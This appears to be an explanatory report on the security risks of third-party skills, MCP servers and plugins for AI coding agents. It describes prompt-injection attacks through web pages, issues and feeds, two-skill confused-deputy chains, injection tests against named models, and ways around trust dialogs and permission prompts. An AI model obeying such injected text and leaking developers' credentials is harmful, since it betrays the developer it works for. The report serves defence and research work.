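# How third-party add-ons for AI coding agents widen the attack surface of developer workstations

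## Coding agents and the add-ons they install

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model do programming work on a computer, such as reading and writing files, running commands and installing software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Developers extend these programs with add-ons, often written by strangers. The add-ons run on the same machine that holds the developer's source code, passwords and access keys, so an attacker who gets a malicious one installed may gain access to them.

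### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this goes in Codex:

1. The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, and the user's request.
2. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, for example a shell command that lists the files in a folder. (A shell is the text interface through which people and programs give commands to a computer.)
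3. The harness carries out the tool call and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. If a developer asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The user's request, file contents, command output and the text of any add-on all go into the same growing prompt. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but the model still has to infer from the text which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on.

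The harness runs under the developer's user account, so by default it has the developer's access. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can run any command the developer could type. The harness can restrict this access. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer has to approve file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the developer. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a process can use. As of January 2026, that sandbox covered only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from add-ons ran outside it and, Bolin notes, had to supply their own safeguards.

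### What installing an add-on does

A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds written instructions for the agent, and sometimes scripts and reference data. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and Codex and Google's Gemini CLI also support them. To install a skill, the user copies its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user doesn't have to approve anything else. Claude Code loads a short description of each skill at the start of a session, and the full text only when a task calls for it. Most skills contain no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 11.8% to 15.7% of the skills collected from two marketplaces and GitHub, and in 44.1% of those from a third marketplace, ClawHub. A skill without scripts can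 still do harm, because its text can direct the agent to run commands.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for such connections. One server might let the agent query a database, and another might let it open tickets in an issue tracker. To install a server, the user adds an entry to a settings file with a name and either a web address or a command that starts the server. If the entry holds a command, the harness launches the server as a process on the developer's machine, and that command may first download the server from the internet. The names and descriptions of the server's tools then go into the model's prompt. In Claude Code, a project can keep these entries in a file inside its repository, so anyone who copies the repository also gets the entries. Anthropic cautions that this file does not list every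 server a session can load, because plugins can add servers too.

A plugin bundles skills, MCP server settings and other parts. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, when a developer installs one, Claude Code also installs any plugins it declares as dependencies and records the plugin as enabled in a settings file. The developer chooses whether to enable it in one repository, in every project on the machine, or for everyone who works in the repository, though each collaborator still has to run the install once. A details pane lists what the plugin will add, but for plugins from a local or custom marketplace it can show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Some plugins install by running a command that the marketplace specifies, and Claude Code shows the user this command for approval before running it.

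Plugins can also carry hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as when a session starts or before each tool call. A skill takes effect only if the model reads its text and acts on it, whereas a command hook runs without any decision by the model. Anthropic warns in its hooks reference that command hooks run "with your full user permissions".

Editor extensions add functions to a code editor such as VS Code, which installs and runs them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that browser extensions run their code in a sandbox, while editor extensions, MCP servers and skills all have full code execution. People who know browser extensions may wrongly expect editor extensions to have similar limits.

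The same comparison lists packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, as having full code execution. A package is a software library or program from a registry such as npm or PyPI, its counterpart for Python. Packages usually extend the software under development rather than the agent, so they are not add-ons in the sense used here. However, agents install them during ordinary tasks, and many MCP servers come as packages. The package manager downloads a package and any others it depends on, and it may run an installation script from the package's author. Careful teams pin packages and add-ons, fixing each to an exact version that somebody has reviewed.

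### Marketplaces, OpenClaw and ClawHub

Developers find add-ons in marketplaces, public catalogues that mostly link to add-ons hosted elsewhere. A Claude Code marketplace, for example, is a file in a git repository that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anyone with access to the repository can register the marketplace with a single command. Among the catalogues of skills, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to outside repositories, while skillsmp.com and skills.rest gather skills from public repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found that GitHub hosts most skills and the marketplaces help developers find them. The marketplaces' indexes listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the linked repositories.

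ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, hosts its own files. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, relies on an external model such as Claude or GPT, and takes requests through messaging apps like Telegram and Signal. Early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot, its names before January 30, 2026. OpenClaw is more a general assistant than a coding agent, but it uses the same kind of skill folder as coding agents, and marketplaces including ClawHub have carried malware.

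Installing a skill from ClawHub puts its folder into the agent's workspace, and the agent picks it up in its next session. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the project's documentation from before its version 2.0 of August 2026, describes a registry that is open by default: anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old can publish, automated scanners check each release, and moderators handle user reports. Holzbauer and colleagues describe ClawHub as a marketplace that curates and reviews uploads, but "curates" seems too strong a word for this arrangement.

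### The Agent Plugins specification

Until the summer of 2026, developers had to repackage a plugin for each agent. On August 6 a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open format that packs skills and MCP servers into one plugin for any agent that supports the format. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), the publishers included AWS, Anysphere (the maker of the editor Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

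Under the specification, a plugin is a directory with a plugin.json file at its top level. Skills go in a skills folder, and MCP server settings go in mcp.json. Version 1.0 covers only these two kinds of component. Its designers left hooks out because each agent still handles them differently, but a plugin may include hooks in a separate directory that one agent defines and the others ignore.

Only two fields in plugin.json are required, the format version and the plugin's name. Eight more are optional, including author, licence and repository. There is no standard field for declaring what the plugin needs to access, although an agent's maker can define one for its own product. The specification requires agents to reject file paths in the package that lead outside the plugin's directory. This protects against a plugin that passes off another file on the machine as part of itself but, as the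 specification states, does not restrict the plugin's server once it is running. The specification also allows each agent to determine whether the server inherits the developer's environment variables, which are named settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep access keys in these variables.

In Google's announcement, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) list other features the format leaves out, including an installation mechanism, permissions, sandboxing requirements, and any check of where a plugin came from. They defend the omission by arguing that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That is a fair point about design, but the label "supports Agent Plugins" therefore gives a developer no information about safety, and a malicious plugin becomes as portable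 as any other. Lens, a software vendor whose product loads plugins in this format, tells its users to treat a plugin like any binary they are about to run.

### How fast the catalogues have grown

Liu and colleagues crawled skillsmp.com in December 2025, about two months after skills first appeared in Claude Code, and found 15,082 skills. A crawl of the same marketplace a month later found 73,193, according to a later study cited by Pandey and colleagues. Some of this nearly fivefold increase could be due to better coverage, since Liu and colleagues had to enumerate the site through its search function, which can miss listings.

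By March 2026 Holzbauer and colleagues had collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. The GitHub search contributed 91,583 of these after duplicates were removed. Because the sources differ, this total does not continue the skillsmp.com series. On March 9 ClawHub offered 18,412 skills, SkillsDirectory 36,109 and Skills.sh 86,800, with many skills listed on more than one marketplace. The number of skills updated each week had been rising on every platform. Skills pose no danger unless someone installs them, and these figures count only the skills available, not how many developers have installed each one.

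### Security terms

The *attack surface* of a system is the set of points where an attacker could get in or do something. A laptop has a larger attack surface with file sharing on than with it off, whether or not anyone attacks it. A related measure for add-ons is *exposure*, how much harm an add-on's capabilities would allow, whatever its author intends. A well-meant skill that deploys software to a company's servers has high exposure. Researchers estimate exposure by reading an add-on's files and by *detonation*, running the add-on in an isolated environment and recording what it does.

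A *trust boundary* is a point where code, instructions or data pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where someone should check them. The warning a computer shows before opening a program downloaded from an unknown website is one such check. Copying a stranger's skill into an agent's folder also crosses a trust boundary, usually with no warning.

In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker reaches victims by compromising something they already trust and install. For example, a thief might take over the account of a popular package's maintainer and publish a new version that steals passwords. Everyone who updates becomes a victim, even though they did nothing unusual. Kapner (2026) concludes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that anyone who installs a plugin trusts its developer's whole release process as well as the developer.

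*Prompt injection* is the placing of text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a project's README might tell AI agents to send the project's settings to an outside address. A human reader would find this odd and ignore it, but an agent that opened the file to learn how to build the project may comply, because the text is in the same prompt as the developer's request.

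*Ambient authority* is access that a program has because of who runs it, without having to request permission. A word processor can usually open every document its user can open, including those it doesn't need. A phone app that must request access to the camera does not have ambient authority over it.

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the case of a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in that directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Pandey and colleagues apply both ideas to skills. In their account, installing a skill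 creates no new privileges, but it lets the skill direct an agent that already holds the developer's privileges. A skill that turns those privileges against the developer makes the agent a confused deputy.

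## What an installed add-on can reach

An add-on usually has the same access as the developer, which on a work laptop includes source code and many credentials, or *secrets* (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems). Janus and Simpson (2026) write in *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* that attackers also want these machines because developers write software that other people run. Whoever controls a developer's workstation may be able to tamper with every product that depends on that developer's work.

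### What a workstation holds

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, has mapped where credentials collect. The table follows its *Laptop as credential store* and adds source code.

| Asset | Where it usually sits | What it opens beyond the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Project folders | Trade secrets and internal settings; with write access to the shared repository, the product itself |
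| SSH and signing keys | A folder in the home directory, often without a passphrase | Servers and repositories; the ability to sign code changes as the developer |
| Cloud credentials | Files that cloud command-line tools write at login | Storage, computing and production systems |
| Registry tokens | Settings files of package managers | Private packages; with publishing rights, new releases to every user of a package |
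| Environment variables | Shell profiles and project files named .env | Databases and online services |
| Shell history | A plain-text log of typed commands | Any service whose key the developer once pasted into a command |
| Browser sessions | The browser's profile folder | Cloud consoles and company applications, already logged in |
| Agent and MCP files | Settings, caches and saved conversations | Services the agent has used or set up |
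| Data exports | Downloads and temporary folders | Customer records, and passwords saved in spreadsheets or database dumps |

Many of the credentials an add-on can reach are more useful to a thief than a password. Zeltser, in *Securing API Keys on Your Workstation*, notes that a stolen API key, the string that identifies a program to an online service, works without the second authentication factor a person would need. A copied browser session also gets past the login. The use of stolen SSH keys is hard to detect because it looks like the developer logging in. A publishing token can do the widest damage because its holder can send a malicious release to people who have never heard of the developer.

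Some secrets are better protected. Claude Code keeps its login token in the operating system's encrypted keyring, and a password manager encrypts its contents while locked. Encryption helps less once the developer has unlocked the store. In May 2026 attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console, a popular VS Code extension. It tried to collect SSH keys, .env files, cloud credentials, package tokens and material from open sessions of the password manager 1Password, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* One affected machine belonged to a GitHub employee. The attacker then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026).

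One stolen credential can also give an attacker access to others. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* describes an intrusion that began with a compromised npm package on a developer's workstation. The package collected login tokens, one of which gave access to the company's GitHub repositories. The company's cloud platform accepted GitHub's verification of certain automated jobs, which let the attacker obtain temporary cloud credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* reports that the attacker went from the developer's machine to full control of the cloud environment in under 72 hours. Removing cloud keys from the workstation would not have blocked this route, because it relied on a GitHub token.

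### How many credentials researchers have found

The most quoted figure is an average of 150 secrets per developer laptop. It comes from GitGuardian's *Extending our mission with Developer Endpoint Protection*, the launch post for a laptop scanner that the company began selling in June 2026. GitGuardian collected the data from customers in an early-access programme and doesn't give the number of machines or the median. Some machines held thousands of secrets, which raises the average, so the median laptop probably holds fewer than 150. Private keys made up 38% of the unique secrets, and credentials for cloud platforms, identity providers and secret managers made up another 22%. Help Net Security, which reports this breakdown, warns against treating the numbers as an estimate for developers in general.

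A second dataset comes from credentials that a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 stole and posted to GitHub as it spread through npm packages in November 2025. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets across 6,943 machines, or about 42 occurrences per machine. This average is also misleading, because GitGuardian's chart of secrets per machine shows that 3,869 machines (56%) held ten secrets or fewer, while 405 held more than a hundred. In addition, 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners, servers that build, test and release code automatically. The chart doesn't separate them from the laptops, so it doesn't show how many secrets are on a typical developer workstation, although GitGuardian presents it that way.

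Coding agents add to the secrets stored on developer machines. An agent that connects two services may create an API key and leave it in the saved conversation. Some MCP servers copy secrets from a company's central vault into a local settings file, where the copies remain after the task is over. GitGuardian's launch post reports that around 40% of high and critical secrets were in AI tool directories and log files. The company's later inventory attributes more than 40% of all secrets on developer machines to agents, a much broader claim. The narrower claim is safer to rely on, though it also covers log files that may have nothing to do with AI.

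MCP settings files are especially vulnerable because many servers need a key, and popular setup guides tell users to paste it straight into the file. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Google API keys accounted for 19.2% of the valid ones and PostgreSQL connection strings for 14%. The count gives little indication of how many keys are in private files, but it does show that storing keys this way is common. On a laptop, any other program running under the same account can usually read such a file.

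### Same assets, more parties

Pandey and colleagues' point that installing a skill creates no new privileges extends to most add-ons, and two sets make it precise. Let *A* be the assets that a session of the agent can reach. Let *P* be the parties who can supply code or instructions that the session will carry out, such as the developer, the maker of the agent and the authors of software already on the machine. After an installation:

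- *A* is the same as before.
- *P* has gained the add-on's author, and anyone able to change what that author ships.

A longer list of parties increases the risk even if *A* never changes, because any one party may be able to reach all of *A*. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a 1% chance per year of turning hostile or losing control of its account, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one of *n* parties is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for five parties and 18% for twenty. Real parties are not equally risky or independent, but the chance still rises with the number of parties.

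*P* can also grow to include people the developer never chose. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026), a study of skills in popular GitHub repositories, describes one from Streamlit, a toolkit for building web applications. The skill directs the agent to treat the text of an issue, a public request or bug report, as the specification for a new feature, and to build it without pausing for approval. Its author meant no harm, but anyone who can write in the issue tracker can now give instructions to an agent on a developer's machine.

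The claim that *A* stays fixed needs some qualification, because a developer who gives a new MCP server its own database password adds an asset to the machine. The claim also refers to the user account, which may have more access than the agent does. In January 2026, Codex's sandbox did not cover add-ons' tools, so a new add-on could open files that the model's shell commands could not.

A skill's author can list tools that the skill pre-approves. Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent, this list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools without restricting any others. The list gives the session no new access, but the developer loses the chance to refuse those tools before they run.

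### How add-ons compare with ordinary packages

Add-ons change very little about the risk of file theft, because developers have been running strangers' packages with this same access for years. Zeltser cites the 2025 compromise of nx, a JavaScript build tool, in which attackers took API and SSH keys from over a thousand developer machines.

In March 2026 the security firm Koi found a malicious copy of a web-crawling MCP server on npm. Koi's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* (2026) argues that such a server is especially dangerous because the coding tool gives it credentials, while other malware has to search for them. That is true of any keys in the server's own settings. But an ordinary package's installation script also normally inherits any credentials in the environment variables of the shell that started it, so a malicious MCP server mostly has no special advantage over a malicious ordinary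 package.

Skills differ more from packages because their instructions can be in prose. A reviewer can search a package for code that opens a network connection, but a skill can tell the agent to open one in an ordinary sentence. Scripts inside a skill deserve the same suspicion as any other code, but reviewing only the scripts isn't enough. Janus and Simpson report that ClawHub's audits catch known malware and flag suspicious domains but miss subtler manipulation, such as an affiliate link added to every recommendation. They also point out that a company may audit its software dependencies carefully and still have no controls on the files its agents read.

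An agent can follow a skill's written instructions using whatever tools and logins it has. These instructions can be general because the agent works out the steps, whereas malicious code needs a routine for every service it abuses. If the developer has already told the agent always to allow a certain shell command, a skill can also have the agent run it without prompting the developer again.

Malicious instructions are easier to detect or stop than malicious code in a package, which runs without passing through the harness. The model may recognise an instruction as malicious and refuse it, and the harness can record or block a tool call.

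An installation script runs once and a library runs when a program calls it, but the agent reads a skill's description at the start of every session, and an MCP server can keep running while the developer opens new files and logs in to new services. This mainly makes persistence more convenient for an attacker, since conventional malware can also set itself to restart. The Canadian alert includes instructions for Nx Console's users to check their Macs for malware that does this.

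### When two harmless add-ons combine

So far each add-on has stood alone, but an agent can use several in one task and carry the output of one into another. Suppose a developer has installed a skill that searches private files and a second skill that posts status updates to a web address. The file searcher sends nothing anywhere. The status poster has nothing private to send. Then:

1. The developer asks the agent to summarise a web page.
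2. Text hidden in the page tells the agent to find the file of cloud keys and include it in a status update.
3. The agent takes this for part of its instructions and runs the file search.
4. It passes the result to the status poster, which sends the keys out.

Both skills did what their documentation promises, and nobody had tampered with either. The attacker only had to write a web page.

One add-on can leak data that another has collected, without the agent carrying it between them. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies SSH keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author, written on the assumption that the folder holds only diagnostic files, uploads recent files from it to a public clipboard service. An attacker can publish the keys by getting the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill. The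 developer approved both skills, but Gandhi and colleagues argue that approving each one does not authorise every transfer of data between them.

An agent with an unrestricted shell can already read files and send them, even with no skills installed. Combinations of skills therefore matter most to developers who have limited the agent to a few approved routes, because two routes that each passed review can combine into one that nobody reviewed.

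The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of add-ons. With *n* add-ons there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 add-ons and 190 for 20. Most pairs will be harmless. If three of the ten add-ons read private data and two others send data out, only 6 of the 45 pairs (3 × 2) combine a reader with a sender. A reviewer would still have to check all 45, and that count leaves out longer chains, since ten add-ons also form 120 groups of three.

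### Searching real skills for risky combinations

*Scan Before You Install* is an attempt to find such combinations among skills that people actually publish. Gandhi and colleagues took the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories containing skills and removed translated and duplicate copies from one of them, which left 1,587 skills. They checked each skill against all the others, as if a user were adding it to a machine that already had the rest. The check went as follows:

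1. A scanner records what each skill reads, writes, runs and sends.
2. It links two skills if one writes a file or environment variable that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. A language model proposes further links that appear only in the wording of the instructions.
3. Fixed rules search the links for dangerous routes, such as one from a skill that handles sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.
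4. A language model tests each route against the skills' files. It must quote evidence that the agent could carry the output all the way in normal use, and that the result would exceed what the user authorised.
5. Three security analysts from outside the research team review the routes that survive.

Two pairs of skills remained. One combines a skill that retrieves past Claude Code conversations with one that posts messages on Slack. The other combines a skill that monitors news feeds with one that diagnoses login problems with a remote server and has access to the login token. An attacker can publish a feed item containing a web address and get the agent to run the diagnosis against that address, making the diagnostic skill a confused deputy that sends the token to the attacker.

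The researchers attacked both pairs in a sandbox with fake secrets, 12 times per model. For the Slack pair, they gave the agent standing approval for shell commands and hid an instruction in a GitHub issue that the agent had supposedly read in an earlier session.

| Pair of skills | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history and Slack: agent followed the hidden instruction | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
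| Feed monitor and login diagnosis: fake token reached the attacker | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

In the other ten Slack runs, GPT-5.2-Codex recognised the attack and reported it to the user. Twelve runs are too few to estimate the attack's success rate precisely, and newer models may resist better. Still, an attacker who can try many machines doesn't need a high rate.

The scanner found only two such pairs among 1,587 skills, which form about 1.26 million pairs. Only the Slack case involves separate developers, since both skills in the other pair come from one repository. The count is probably low partly because the scanner requires strong evidence, and nobody knows how many real cases it missed. On SCR-Bench, a public benchmark adapted for the study, it caught 665 of 668 risky sets of skills and wrongly flagged 9 of 657 safe ones. But the benchmark's risky skills were designed to interact, which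 may make them easier to spot than accidental combinations.

Flaws inside single skills were more common. The same study found 41 distinct flaws across 23 of the 75 repositories, and 21 of these flaws let outside content control the code or commands that a skill runs. The analysts saw no sign of malice in the affected skills and rated all but 12 of the 53 confirmed findings as low severity. None of the four skills in the two risky pairs was among the affected skills, so a reviewer who scanned each skill separately with this tool would have passed all four.

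For the Slack pair, Gandhi and colleagues considered eight replacement skills in search of a safer way to send messages. Two only instruct the agent to ask for confirmation, which an injected instruction could override. The scanner recommended a skill from Slack that sends messages through an MCP tool with its own approval setting, so a developer can leave shell commands pre-approved and still confirm each message before it is sent.

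## The trust boundaries and who checks them

Suppose a developer installs a Claude Code plugin that writes release notes. The plugin contains a skill, a command (a stored prompt that the developer runs by typing its name), a script that collects recent code changes, and settings for an MCP server that posts the notes to the company's issue tracker. Six trust boundaries lie between the plugin's author and the company's systems.

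| Boundary | What the check covers | Who checks | What the user has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher to marketplace | Known malware and suspicious patterns, on some marketplaces | The marketplace's operator | Nothing |
| Marketplace to agent program | The plugin's description and list of parts | The user | Whether to install it, and for which projects |
| Add-on text to model context | Signs of prompt injection, in some kinds of text | An automated filter and the model itself | Nothing |
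| Model to shell | The command that the model wants to run | Permission rules, then the user or a classifier | In manual mode, whether to run it |
| Project folder to agent | Whether the user has trusted this folder before | The agent program, then the user | Whether to trust the folder |
| Workstation to company systems | Whether the credential is valid | The company's service | Usually nothing |

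### Publishing and installing

The owner of a Claude Code marketplace decides how closely to examine a plugin before listing it. Kapner's article for Red Hat describes a system with no central vetting and no code signing. A signature would let the agent program verify who made a plugin and whether anyone had altered it since. Catalogues of MCP servers can be just as open. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the company tried to list a malicious test entry in 11 of them, and nine accepted it.

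The developer makes the next check alone. The plugin's details pane lists its parts but doesn't show what the script does or what the server does with the data it receives. To learn that, the developer would have to read the files. Kapner writes that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code, though the article gives no figures.

### What one approval covers

After installation, the parts of the plugin can set each other off:

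1. The developer asks for release notes, and the agent loads the skill.
2. The skill directs the agent to use the plugin's command.
3. The command has the agent run the script.
4. The script contacts the server, which holds a login for the issue tracker.

Kapner calls this transitive trust. The developer agreed to the installation but not to each of these steps. In manual mode, the developer gets a prompt before the agent runs the script, unless an earlier approval covers it. The prompt shows the command that starts the script, but not the script's contents. Whatever the script does next happens outside the harness and produces no further prompts.

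Approving the plugin also means trusting people outside its repository. If the MCP server runs on somebody else's computer, the server's operator can change what it returns without changing the plugin's files. Reviewers of the plugin wouldn't see this change, because the plugin contains only the server's address.

A developer who approves an ordinary package also accepts its dependencies, much as approving a skill extends to the programs it calls. A package manager can at least record those dependencies in a lock file for a reviewer to check. A skill has no comparable list, since its calls to other programs may be anywhere in its prose or scripts.

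### Text entering the model's context

The user isn't asked anything when a skill's text reaches the model. Anthropic says Claude Code adds the text to the conversation once and keeps it there until the session ends. When a long conversation fills up, the harness replaces it with a summary and re-attaches up to 5,000 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) from each recently used skill. An instruction in the release-notes skill can therefore still influence the agent after the developer moves on to another task.

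Anthropic screens some of what the model reads. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that scans files, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools. If something looks like prompt injection, the filter adds a warning for the model but doesn't remove the text. Skills aren't among the listed inputs, and they would be hard to screen this way because a skill is supposed to contain instructions.

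ClawHub scans skills, and Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that reads the prose in skill files, so Kapner goes too far in describing them as the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. But these tools examine a skill before installation, not when its text reaches the model.

A plugin can also carry outside text into the model's context. Kapner recounts Pluto Security's finding that Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel that the model treated as trusted. Anyone who could add a file to the project could therefore give the model instructions. Pluto tested Claude Opus 4.6 with five malicious texts that looked like ordinary project conventions. All five made the model leak environment variables and local secrets, and it flagged none of them as an attack.

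A skill normally acts only through the model's decisions, but a Claude Code skill can also include shell commands that the harness runs before it sends the text to the model, so the model cannot block them. The harness replaces each command with its output. For example, a skill that summarises code changes can reach the model with the changes already filled in. Users can turn this feature off for skills they install, and a company can enforce that setting.

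### From the model to the shell

Before the harness runs a command from the model, it checks the command against the user's permission rules. A rule can deny the command, require the user's approval or allow it without approval. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Text in a malicious skill may lead the model to attempt a denied command, but it can't override the deny rule.

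These rules have limits because they match the text of a command. A developer who allows the command that runs a project's tests also allows everything in the test script, including anything someone adds later. A deny rule may also miss the same program when it is started another way, so Anthropic recommends a sandbox for restrictions that have to hold.

In manual mode, read-only commands, such as listing a folder or searching a file, normally run without a prompt. For other commands, the developer can approve once, refuse, or choose "don't ask again". The last option saves a rule that applies to every future session in the same repository and also covers skills the developer installs later.

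In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier takes over most of these decisions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not tool output, so hostile text in a web page or a server's reply can't influence it directly. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Both modes check only the actions the agent requests. An MCP server running on the developer's machine is a separate process, so it can open files without triggering a prompt or going through the classifier.

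### What the allowed-tools field does

A skill's author can remove some of these prompts in advance. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the skill format, includes an optional allowed-tools field that lists tools "pre-approved to run". The field is experimental, and support varies between agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification as a whole "quite heavily under-specified".

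The name suggests that a skill can use the listed tools and no others, but in Claude Code the field only removes prompts while the skill is active. Let *T* be the tools the agent can call, *U* those the user has already approved, and *L* those the skill lists:

| | Tools the agent can call | Tools that run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without the field | *T* | *U* |
| Skill with the field | *T* | *U* ∪ *L* (everything in either list) |

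The field can only shorten the list of actions that need approval. If the release-notes skill lists only git, the tool that tracks code changes, it can still direct the agent to send data over the network. In manual mode, the developer would get a prompt for this unless an earlier approval covers it. To keep a skill from using a tool, the user has to add a deny rule.

Pandey and colleagues point out that Android apps and browser extensions, unlike skills, can't use a permission they haven't requested. Phone app developers tend to request more than they need, while skill developers more often list less than their skill can do, and nothing compares the list with the skill's contents. The field for this list also can't express access to credentials or environment variables.

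The field's effect depends on where the skill runs. If a skill comes with a project, its approvals take effect once the user trusts the project's folder, so one click can also approve a set of tools. Anthropic advises developers to review a project's skills before trusting it, since a skill "can grant itself broad tool access". According to Anthropic, the field has no effect in programs built with its SDK, a toolkit for making one's own agents. The program's developer sets the approvals instead. A skill that runs without prompts in one program may therefore trigger them in another.

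### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; the company's earlier account of auto mode gave 93%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for tasks, so they don't simply accept whatever the program shows them.

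Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which the system never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

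The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own machines, so real users may do better. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one standing approval for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. These users may never see the prompt that should appear when an add-on directs the agent to do something unusual.

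Auto mode makes many of these decisions more consistently than a tired person would. But it reviews only the agent's actions, so people still decide without it whether to install a plugin or trust a folder.

### Opening a project folder

If a developer adds a plugin's MCP server to a project's shared settings, those settings can start a program on the machine of any colleague who copies the repository. Repositories can also contain hooks, skills and permission rules. Agents therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder before they load its settings.

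In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported that one click was enough to run a project's hooks in Claude Code. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) recount in *Caught in the Hook* that the dialog's wording about executing files "with your permission" led them to expect another prompt before any command ran, but none appeared. Anthropic responded in August with a clearer warning.

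The researchers then looked for a way around the new dialog and found that a project could contain both an MCP server and a setting that approved the server in advance. They had the server's start command open a calculator. When they launched Claude Code, the calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the flaw's official record in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, lists versions before 1.0.111 as vulnerable. Anthropic fixed the flaw in September 2025 by making servers wait for the user's approval.

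Another setting could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the developer's Anthropic API key, to an attacker's server before the user answered the dialog. Anthropic fixed that in December 2025. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a setting that names a script for supplying an API key. Claude Code also ran that script before the user answered the dialog.

These repairs made the program wait for an answer, but they left open what a yes permits. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, examined four command-line agents. In all four, a project could start its own MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the dialog, and "yes" was the preselected answer. The dialogs differed in how much they told the user:

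| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's dialog was more informative before version 2.1, when it included a warning about MCP servers and an option to trust the folder while leaving the servers switched off. The newer dialog contained the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and described the agent as working with the files "here", although an MCP server can read files anywhere in the user's account.

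Anthropic documents a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. In the version Adversa tested, 2.1.129, a settings file in the same project could give that approval in advance. Adversa contrasts this with a project's attempt to turn off permission prompts, which made Claude Code show a red warning with "No, exit" preselected. Even with those prompts off, the model would still have had to decide to run something, whereas an MCP server starts without any decision by the model.

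Programs on both sides of this comparison have since changed, but the basic behaviour continued into the summer. *Before the First Prompt* (Vaughan, 2026) cites an August report by Datadog Security Labs that Codex and Claude Code could both run a project's code after the user trusted the project but before they typed a request.

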